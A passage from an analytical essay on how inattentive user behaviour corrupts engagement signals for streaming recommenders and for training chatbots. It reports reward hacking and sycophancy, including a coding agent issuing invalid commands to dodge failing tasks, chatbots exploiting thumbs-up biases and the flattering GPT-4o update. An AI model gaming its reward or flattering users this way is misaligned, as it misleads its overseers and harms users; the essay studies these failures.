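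That figure needs some caution. In the paper's appendix, 17 requests changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 did when only the less consistent ones voted. Some verdicts evidently change whichever half is left out, as one would expect with panels of five. The measure can also penalise careful people. Requests on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings than someone who marks the whole theme as dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

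They also consider the objection that these inconsistencies are just inattention. They reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, though a person who passes one check may still skim the next item. More careful reading would probably have prevented the rating of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question, but it would not have given anyone a stable opinion about a reply to "Hello".

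## Why optimising the signal makes the error worse

Platforms record very large numbers of plays and clicks, but more data averages out only random errors. Errors from inattention mostly remain, because attention varies systematically with what is playing, the time of day and what the interface does when people do nothing.

Imagine that viewers attend to a breakfast quiz for 25 minutes on average and to a gentle travel series for 20. Nobody sleeps through the quiz, but many people play the travel series in bed, and playback after they fall asleep raises its average to 30 minutes. For each show, the length of individual plays has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. A platform that wants to rank the shows by attention should put the quiz first. If it ranked them by average playback time, it would put the travel series first about 65 per cent of the time with ten plays of each show, 88 per cent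 of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

A recommender also acts on its ranking, so it will offer the travel series to more people. If its data include the time of day, it will offer the series mostly at bedtime, when the extra minutes are recorded. The error in what the platform shows people can therefore be much larger than the average error across the catalogue, even if that average is small.

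### How costly attention favours the default

Economists have a formula for how defaults and attention combine. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study people who can investigate their options before choosing but find it costly to do so. The cost is proportional to how much the investigation reduces their uncertainty, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions they would have to ask. People who make the best of this trade-off choose option i with probability

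P(i) = pᵢe^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼe^(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is what the option is really worth, λ is the cost of a unit of information, and pᵢ is how often the person would choose that option on average, across all the situations they might be in. If information is free, they always pick the best option. As λ rises, their choices depend less on what the options are worth and more on the weights pᵢ.

When an episode ends, a viewer can stop or let the next one play. To see the effect of λ, we can fix the weights at 0.1 for stopping and 0.9 for continuing, and make stopping worth 2 units more than continuing tonight. If λ is 1, stopping gets 0.1 × e², or 0.74, and continuing gets 0.9, so the viewer stops 45 per cent of the time (0.74/1.64). The table compares this with two other ways of setting the weights.

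| Cost of attention, λ | Stops, if the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 | Stops, if the weights are equal | Stops, if the viewer chooses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 98% | 93% |
| 1 | 45% | 88% | 47% |
| 5 | 14% | 60% | 0% |

Stopping is better by the same amount in every row. But with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, a platform that assumed the more common choice was the preferred one would be right only in the first row.

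With equal weights, the formula becomes the multinomial logit model, which economists commonly use to infer preferences from choices. If viewers stop 14 per cent of the time, an analyst using the standard version, with λ at 1, would conclude that they value continuing 1.8 units more than stopping. The analyst would be wrong about both which option they prefer and by how much.

Fixed weights are a simplification, because in the theory people also choose the weights, based on what they expect. The last column of the table is for a viewer who expects continuing to be worth 2 units more on four nights in five, and stopping to be worth 2 units more on one night in five. It shows the share of nights when stopping is better on which they do stop. Once λ passes about 1.4, working out which kind of night it is isn't worth the effort, so they always let the next episode play. Nobody could tell from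 a log of a million such nights which ones the viewer should have ended earlier.

In this model, doubling the stakes has the same effect on choices as halving the effort of paying attention. People therefore investigate more before they choose a job than before they let another episode play. The small choices that platforms record most often are likely to be among the least carefully considered.

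The theory fits autoplay imperfectly. Its weights come from people's beliefs about their options, and it doesn't account for the effort an option requires, such as finding the remote. A sleeping viewer also doesn't weigh options at all. The nearest equivalent in the theory is an infinite λ, at which people take the option that looked best in advance, regardless of what it is worth now.

### What a learner can recover from corrupted feedback

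A platform might try to learn which of its signals to trust. Everitt and colleagues worked out when this is possible, using the corrupted reward channel described earlier, R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). For a streaming service, the situation s could be a show playing at a particular hour. The true reward Ṙ(s) is the show's value to the viewer, and the observed reward R̂(s) is the logged watch time. The corruption function C_s changes the breakfast figure little but inflates the bedtime one.

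"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it give the highest possible reading. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead. But if any kind of corruption is possible, the reading for cakes could be the false one, and the shower could really be as good as its reading.

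No learner can solve this problem in general, because every possible world has the mirror image described earlier, with opposite rewards and identical observations. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a strategy that averages 0.8 in one world averages 0.2 in the other. A strategy's shortfall is the gap between its average reward and the best that someone who knew the truth could do. The worst-case shortfall of any strategy is therefore at least half that of the worst strategy.

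The log alone can't rule out the mirror world, in which viewers dislike exactly the shows they seem to enjoy most. Few people would take that possibility seriously for television, but excluding it requires an assumption about viewers, and some natural assumptions are too weak. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two situations are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful. Even a learner given this information and designed to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step, because it settles on one situation, which may be corrupt.

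Part of the trouble is that an ordinary reinforcement learner learns a situation's reward only by being in it. If the shower always gives a false reading, returning to it will never reveal the fault. Likewise, a platform that learns about a bedtime show only from bedtime playback will keep getting the same inflated figure.

A learner can correct for this error by observing a situation from somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and a platform could ask viewers in the morning about the show that was on when they fell asleep. Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one from a place known to be free of corruption. It can also do so by majority vote if at most q places are corrupt and it can observe each situation from more than 2q places. With two corrupt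 places, for example, five views are enough, because the three uncorrupted ones must agree.

Watch time, completion and a rating predicted from play patterns may look like three separate sources of evidence, but a sleeping viewer can distort all of them at once. If a platform adds two accurate surveys, three of its five sources are still wrong, and a majority vote will favour the error. The proof also applies better to faulty sensors than to faulty judgement. Everitt and colleagues accept that human evaluations can have their own systematic errors, which probably need different assumptions.

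### What happens when a platform picks the highest score

Selection can cause problems even when errors are random and average zero. For example, suppose a catalogue has 1,000 videos, and each video's score is its value plus an error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across the whole catalogue, the score is then an unbiased estimate of value.

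If the platform could see value directly, it would pick a video worth 3.2 on average, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws. It sees only the score, which varies more, so the highest score averages 4.6 (3.24 × √2). Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. The top-scoring video is therefore worth 2.3 on average, and choosing it raises the average error from zero to 2.3.

| Catalogue | Top score | Value of the top scorer | Value of the best video |
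|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 videos | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 videos | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 videos, error twice as variable | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Searching a larger catalogue finds a better video here, but the overestimate grows as fast as the value. A platform that knew how variable the errors were could correct the estimate. In the first two rows, it would do this by halving every score. The same video would still come top, because shrinking all the scores by the same proportion doesn't change their order.

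These figures apply when very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when optimising a faulty score produces no benefit at all, which depends largely on how often very large errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### When a few errors are enormous

A quantity X has a heavy tail if the chance that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(ax) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every a above zero. Wealth has a heavy tail, with a few people holding many thousands of times the average, whereas adult height has a light tail and nobody is ten times as tall as average.

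Suppose a platform keeps only items whose score, meaning value plus error, exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of value and have light enough tails, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining items rises without limit. If instead the errors have a heavy tail and value has a much lighter one, this average falls back towards the average of the whole catalogue. This happens because a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error, so it gives almost no information about value.

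Selecting for longer plays can also increase the share that come from sleeping viewers. Suppose awake viewers leave a video at a constant rate, after ten minutes on average, while one viewer in 100 falls asleep and leaves it running for at least three hours. Sleepers then account for about 7 per cent of plays longer than 20 minutes and 80 per cent of those longer than an hour. Among plays longer than three hours, there is roughly one awake viewer for every 660,000 sleepers. A recommender that treated the longest plays as a sign of intense interest would be relying almost entirely on plays by sleeping viewers.

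Real audiences are more varied, and plenty of people stay awake through a three-hour film. Playback also can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because the night ends and some services eventually stop playing. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. That seems plausible for unattended playback, because differences in interest often change playback time by minutes, while differences in sleep often change it by hours. A platform would need to know how unattended hours are spread across videos, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this.

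Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard in chatbot training fail. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. But a model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and once give an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 10 although its behaviour had hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards have a heavy tail, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

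They found little sign of this problem in the reward models they tested. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. An automated search for text with unusually high scores also found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and a reward based on hours of playback could behave quite differently.

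Optimising the score can also fail when errors are light-tailed, because errors may depend on value. In one of the paper's examples, value follows a standard normal distribution. Items with values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the score looks unbiased. But as the score threshold rises, the average value of the items above it tends to zero, because the highest scores belong to items with middling values and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this general kind explains earlier experiments in which optimising against a reward model eventually reduced true quality.

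This could well happen on a streaming service. A very bad video may wake people up or drive them away, and an excellent one may keep them awake, so the amount of unattended playback may be hardest to predict for pleasant but forgettable videos.

A platform could limit the error by capping the signal. If it counted no more than an hour of any play, a sleeper could add at most an hour to a video's total. But the cap would also hide the difference between somebody who enjoyed one hour and somebody who enjoyed three. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its designers cap the reward, the program has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses, which may matter most.

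Everitt and colleagues analyse another option, quantilisation, in which the learner picks at random from a group of high-scoring situations instead of always taking the highest. If 0.1 per cent of situations are corrupt, good ones are plentiful and the learner can stay in whichever it picks, its average shortfall is at most about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. When errors are mild, however, quantilisation does worse than taking the top scorer. In the catalogue of 1,000 videos, a random pick from the top 100 would be worth about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer.

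### Content made for people who aren't paying attention

So far the catalogue has been fixed, but the people who fill it also respond to engagement signals. Suppose that sleep videos make up 10 per cent of new uploads and collect 5 per cent more minutes per viewer than other videos. If makers divide their effort each round in proportion to the minutes each kind collected in the previous round, sleep videos will make up 23 per cent of uploads after 20 rounds and 56 per cent after 50, even if nobody wants more of them than before.

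Music streaming provides the clearest documented case of such an incentive. Until 2024, Spotify paid royalties on any recording played for at least 30 seconds. Korn explained in the CNN article *Spotify to slash royalties for rain sounds, white noise* that half a minute of white noise earned as much as a song. Someone who slept for eight hours to 30-second rain clips would have generated 960 payable plays, compared with 15 for someone who listened closely to four-minute songs for an hour.

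Uploaders therefore had a reason to cut long recordings into short pieces. In November 2023, Spotify announced that noise recordings would have to last at least two minutes to earn anything. The rule covered recordings such as nature sounds, machine noises and silence (Fortune, 2023). Two minutes of noise would then produce one payable play instead of four. According to *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties*, by the music distributor RouteNote, this removed the incentive to make tracks artificially short.

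Spotify also said it would value these plays at a "fraction" of music plays, but gave no figure. Billboard (2023), citing an unnamed source, reported one fifth. The figure appears to be right, because a help page from another distributor, Soundrop (*Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*), gives the same 80 per cent reduction as a rule for its customers. Under the new rules, the night of rain would count for at most 48 song plays (240 plays at a fifth of the rate) instead of 960.

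Spotify argued, in a statement Korn quoted, that noise uploaders had been earning "well beyond their contribution to listeners". This may be fair to musicians, but Spotify was judging a type of recording rather than listeners' attention. Rain sounds can be worth a lot to a person who can't sleep without them. Soundrop defines noise as audio with neither music nor speech, so quiet piano music played to the same sleeper would still earn the full rate. Makers of background music have much the same incentive as before. Deezer also announced restrictions on payments for noise, according to RouteNote's *What are non-musical, non-artist noise audio recordings?*.

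### Scripts for viewers on their phones

The evidence about television scripts is more disputed. *Local Production for Global Streamers* (Idiz, 2024) provides the best of it, drawing on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 14 people from the film and television industries of five European countries. Ten were producers, writers or showrunners who had worked for Netflix. One said Netflix had told them young viewers might watch on a phone while talking to friends or doing something else, and that "you need to both show and tell". In practice this meant more narration and more repetition of the plot.

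Two interviewees had heard Netflix use the term "second-screen show", and several others had received similar instructions, known in the industry as notes. Most recipients thought the notes came from executives' instincts rather than data. The interviews were anonymous, about 50 people were invited, and Idiz warns that the results do not represent Netflix's strategy across Europe.

Will Tavlin made the claim more widely known in an essay for the magazine n+1. Several screenwriters told him that Netflix often asked them to have characters announce what they are doing, so that people with the programme on in the background can follow. Tubefilter's *Netflix's notes for screenwriters reveal the flaws in its viewership reports* (2025) used the essay to question how much the company's viewing figures mean. The Week's *Netflix and the second screen phenomenon* cites a similar Guardian report that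 Netflix has told showrunners their scenes weren't "second screen enough".

Early in 2026, Matt Damon and Ben Affleck suggested on Joe Rogan's podcast that Netflix asked film-makers to repeat the plot three or four times in the dialogue. Netflix denied it. Its film chairman, Dan Lin, told reporters in March that "there's no such principle," according to TheWrap's *Netflix Execs Deny Mandated Plot Repeats for Distracted Viewers*. Both sides could be right, since Netflix could have no general principle while some of its executives give such notes on some shows, and the interviewees who knew the term were talking about series for young adults.

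Idiz found firmer evidence that viewing data affect which series are cancelled. The interviewees who had worked with Netflix most recently had all received two figures, 10 and 28 days after release: the number of "starters", who had watched for more than two minutes, and the number of "completers", who had watched 90 per cent. The 28-day figures, particularly for the series' home country, were a deciding factor in some cancellations. If Netflix measures completion by playback, somebody who sleeps through the second half of a series still counts as a completer and so helps the series avoid cancellation.

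Writers also described pressure to make the first 15 minutes as gripping as possible, because Netflix had identified moments in a first episode when many people leave. One writer said these came at two, seven and 15 minutes. This pressure favours scenes that hold people who are awake and might switch off. Later in an episode or at night, a show can also keep its viewing figures up by being easy to leave running.

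A script that people can follow while ironing isn't necessarily worse, and people have always listened to radio drama this way. But such a show will probably play for longer to people who are barely watching. If a recommender counts those minutes as interest, it will recommend the show more widely, including to people who would have preferred something that needed their full attention.

### Videos to sleep through

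Long videos made for people who want to fall asleep are common on YouTube. In September 2025, 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* described channels such as Sleepless Historian and The Snoozetorian, which publish AI-generated history narrations. Nearly all the videos the reporter came across on these channels ran for more than three hours, and one channel had been streaming day and night for weeks.

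The reporter, who often falls asleep to YouTube, discovered the channels when woken at about 3 a.m. by a glitch in an artificial voice. Autoplay had started a two-hour video about medieval peasants, which was now an hour and a quarter in. The video had 2.3 million views. The next night, the reporter's YouTube homepage was full of similar channels.

One would expect this if YouTube had counted the unattended playback as interest. But it is one person's experience, and the reporter deliberately played something to fall asleep to on most nights, so more sleep videos may have been a sensible recommendation. The article documents that the videos exist and that some have large audiences, but it can't show how much of their success came from playback after people had fallen asleep.

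At least one maker counts on that playback. techfordev's blog post *I Built a YouTube Sleep Channel That Runs Itself* describes software that produces ten-hour sleep videos every night, and calls their length "an asset, not a liability" because people fall asleep and let them run. The post puts watch time at eight to ten hours per view, which could be true only if nearly everyone let the video play all night. As one developer's promotional account, it is weak evidence about earnings or what other makers do, but it does show that the incentive is obvious enough for someone to build a business plan around it.

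YouTube has tried to limit the supply of mass-produced videos by barring people from earning money from "repetitive" content. In August, Michigan Public (2025) reported that YouTube had recently widened this rule. None of the people 404 Media interviewed had noticed any effect. One of them, Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, said that others can now make in a day the kind of video that used to take six months. If his video and an automated one each play for three hours beside the same sleeping viewer, they get the same watch time.

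## Training and evaluating AI systems on what users do

An ordinary chatbot replies only when somebody sends a message, so it can't accumulate hours of use while the user sleeps. But people skim its answers, paste them into documents unread and tap a thumbs-up as they leave. Developers use records of this behaviour to train new versions and decide which to release.

| What the user does | What developers usually take it to mean | What a user who skimmed may have done |
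|---|---|---|
| Writes again | The conversation is engaging | Asked for something the answer already contained |
| Asks for a new answer | The first one was poor | Rejected a good answer because it looked long |
| Copies the answer | It was useful | Pasted it somewhere without checking it |
| Accepts or keeps a code edit | The code is right | Pressed a key by reflex, then left the edit alone |
| Gives a thumbs-up or a heart | The answer was good | Reacted to the first line, or was being polite |
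| Returns the next day | The product is useful | Opened the app out of habit |
| Does nothing | Unclear | Gave up after a sentence |

Someone who reads an answer, gets what they need and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who never read it.

### Meta's social chatbots

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of how a company optimises a chatbot for engagement. They worked on Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, they built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

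For each version, trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned from their choices. Other models learned from real users to predict, given a conversation and a reply, whether the user would write again within ten minutes, or would react with a thumbs-up, a heart or a thumbs-down.

Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test against the old one, usually with 10 per cent of traffic on each side. Nie and colleagues measured the breadth of engagement, which is the average share of days on which a user was active, and its depth, which is the average amount of activity (apparently messages sent) among users who were active at all. They also recorded a win rate, or how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply over the old version's for the same prompt.

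| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
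| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both measures, but only six did in their results, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Both increases were statistically significant for four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14).

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' prompts, but the people who used it sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They think training pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but had too little data to judge. They concluded that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, and wrote that later versions did. But version 14's win rate was 68.1 per cent, and that version had the largest rise in breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

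A reward model trained on perfectly careful choices could fail in the same way if the chatbot's replies became different enough from those the reward model had learned from, so none of this is evidence of inattention.

### A thumbs-up on the way out

Nie and colleagues found better evidence of a corrupted feedback channel in the models that predicted users' behaviour. Two of these, which predicted whether users would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, seemed reliable at first because their scores agreed well with the main reward model's. But their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they gave no warning that version 12 would fail.

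Nie and colleagues identified four biases that a chatbot could exploit if developers trained it directly on such predictions. One was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes are common. If users gave a thumbs-up to one farewell in 20 and one mid-conversation reply in 200, a model that predicts thumbs-up would score a farewell ten times as high, mainly because it came last. The chatbot could then raise its score by adding pleasantries throughout the conversation.

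Users also gave a thumbs-up to good answers but rarely to the clarifying questions that led to them, so the predictions favoured long replies over questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of conversation without assessing the reply. It could also use how happy the user had seemed in earlier messages.

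A careful reader could produce any of these patterns. A user who gives a thumbs-up at a farewell may have read every word and be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. The developer makes an error by crediting that thanks to the last reply. People who tap out of politeness, without having read much, would add to this error, but the study didn't count them.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues used the predictions for rejection sampling rather than direct reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a prompt and developers train the chatbot on the highest-scoring one. A bias toward pleasantries can still affect which reply scores highest, but the chatbot has less opportunity to find new ways to exploit it.

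### What people type next

Users also say what they think of an answer in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models.

Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two collections. Positive feedback was praise, such as "Great job!". Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and asking for missing information, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?". In WildChat, one of the collections, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Across both collections, negative feedback was common and praise was rare.

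This suggests that a user continuing a conversation is a doubtful sign of satisfaction. If a user wrote back within ten minutes to complain about a missing label, a model like Meta's would count the reply as a success. The problem is probably smaller for social chatbots, whose users come for the conversation, than for assistants, where a perfect first answer often ends the conversation.

Praise was not a safe guide either. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users congratulating models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Some users were deliberately encouraging the model to go further. These users were paying close attention, but training on their praise would make the model less safe.

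To test whether such feedback can improve a model, Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, they encouraged replies that users had praised and discouraged replies that users had criticised. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new replies for the small models to imitate. It wrote these for random conversations, for criticised replies without seeing the criticism, or for criticised replies after seeing it. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores for training on WildChat.

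| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised replies up, criticised replies down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

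Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but lower scores on WildBench than ignoring it. Imitating the stronger model on random conversations gave higher WildBench scores than any use of feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

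The method for finding feedback may also have contributed to the mixed results. Labelling by hand was too slow for training sets of 20,000 conversations, so GPT-4o-mini identified the feedback. In the fully labelled conversations used to check it, about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback, and it missed nearly two thirds of those that were. The mixed results therefore show only that this way of collecting and using complaints was unreliable, not that complaints are useless.

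Chat logs can reveal inattention better than watch time can. If a user complains that an answer omitted the price when the price is in the third paragraph, a developer can see that the user probably skimmed. A model trained to satisfy every complaint would learn to change complete answers. But the logs can't identify users who skimmed and left without replying.

### Learning from answers that nobody copied

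Most methods for training on clicks or copies need a rule for answers that users don't click or copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that addresses two problems. The first is that the data contain no definite negatives, since a satisfied user may not copy an answer. The second is that people copy some kinds of answer much more than others. They might copy useful factual research into a document, but rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, even one they enjoy.

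The method assumes that

Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they were inclined to act on their opinion. A copy requires both. One part of the model estimates the chance that a user likes a given answer, and another estimates the chance that they act. Together these give the probability that an answer nobody copied was one the user liked.

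Suppose the model starts with a 60 per cent chance that the user likes an answer, and the user doesn't copy it. If people copy 90 per cent of the answers they like, as they might with code, the chance that the user liked it falls to 0.6 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 13 per cent. If people copy only 5 per cent of the answers they like, as in small talk, the chance falls only to 59 per cent. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as training labels instead of zero, then updates both estimates and repeats.

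Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This is hard to achieve because the log shows only how often users both like an answer and act on it. An 18 per cent copying rate could mean that 60 per cent of users like the answer and 30 per cent of those copy it, or that 30 per cent like it and 60 per cent of those copy it. The model has to use patterns across many answers to tell these cases apart.

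On three public datasets, ImplicitRM predicted the true labels much better than a method that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. On one, UltraFeedback, it explained 52 per cent of the variation in the labels, compared with 15 per cent for the simpler method. Chatbots trained with its scores also refused harmful requests more often.

However, Wang and colleagues only simulated users' copying in these experiments, using datasets in which people or an AI model had rated each answer. The simulated chance of copying depended on whether the answer was good, not on whether it was code or small talk, so the experiments only weakly test how the method handles different kinds of answer.

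They also leave out users who copy without reading. ImplicitRM classifies every copied answer as liked, with certainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real positive signals can be wrong, giving misclicks as an example, and leave this to later work. As an illustration that goes beyond their model, suppose a share a of users read the answer, and the rest copy it unread with probability h. If readers like it with probability p and copy what they like with probability t, then

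P(copy) = a·p·t + (1 − a)·h

ImplicitRM has no term for users who copy a response without reading it. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 40 read a long essay, 20 of them like it, and 12 of those 20 copy it. Another 12 users copy it without reading it. The method would label all 24 copies as liked, although half came from people with no opinion of the essay.

Users who neither read nor copy a reply cause fewer problems. The method can treat them as people who were unlikely to act, although it still assigns each of them a probability of having liked a reply they never read. The estimate becomes inaccurate if the share of these users varies with the reply. For example, people might be less likely to read long replies, and the model might then count their inaction as dislike.

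### Code that users accept and keep

Companies that make programming tools get a more practical kind of feedback, because bad code often fails. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described training two of its models on users' responses.

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

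The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect data on it within two hours. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. If the volume of work was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the change was therefore a reduction in suggestions that users didn't accept, which benefits people who find them distracting.

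The account doesn't mention any check on whether users read the suggestions they accepted. Suppose careful programmers would accept a suggestion 10 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is then −0.15, so the model should withhold it. But if one user in five presses Tab by reflex, the acceptance rate rises to 28 per cent and the expected reward to 0.03, and the model learns to show the suggestion. The Tab key also indents code, so some acceptances may be accidental.

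Users are less likely to decide by reflex whether to keep code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with new versions as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the trained version raised the rate at which users kept its edits in their code by 2.28 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. It also replied 10.3 per cent faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality.

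Edits are still kept by default, and a programmer has to notice a fault to remove it, so code with a hidden security flaw can stay in place as long as code that works. Jackson and colleagues argue that faults are harder to get past real users than past a simulated test, because users are trying to get things done. This should hold for code that crashes as soon as they run it, but not for a fault that appears a month later, after the kept edit has been used as a training signal.

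The agent also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up signal created the opposite incentive, favouring long answers over clarifying questions. How often an assistant asks for clarification can thus depend on details of the reward that have little to do with whether it needs any.

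Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That seems plausible for a web page or a game, which a user can try out. It is less obvious for a change to thousands of lines of code, because a person is likely to read less of the code as the agent writes more between checks.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release, and gave its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

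The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

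Before the release, an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidate updates. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the version it released and were more likely to come back to it daily.

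OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But daily return favoured the same version as the thumbs-up did, even though it sounds like a longer-term measure. People may well return for flattery during a test of limited length, and some may do so for much longer.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is often true, since long-run retention can be good evidence of value. But the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some users came back for hours every day with terrible consequences. A measure of daily return would have counted these people among the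 most satisfied users.

The pressure to raise engagement continued after GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Flattery, style and skimming

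The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that user approval can reward flattery, though not much evidence of inattention, because flattery usually works on people who read it. Many of the users who reported intense conversations with ChatGPT were absorbed in them, and reading more carefully would not necessarily have protected them.

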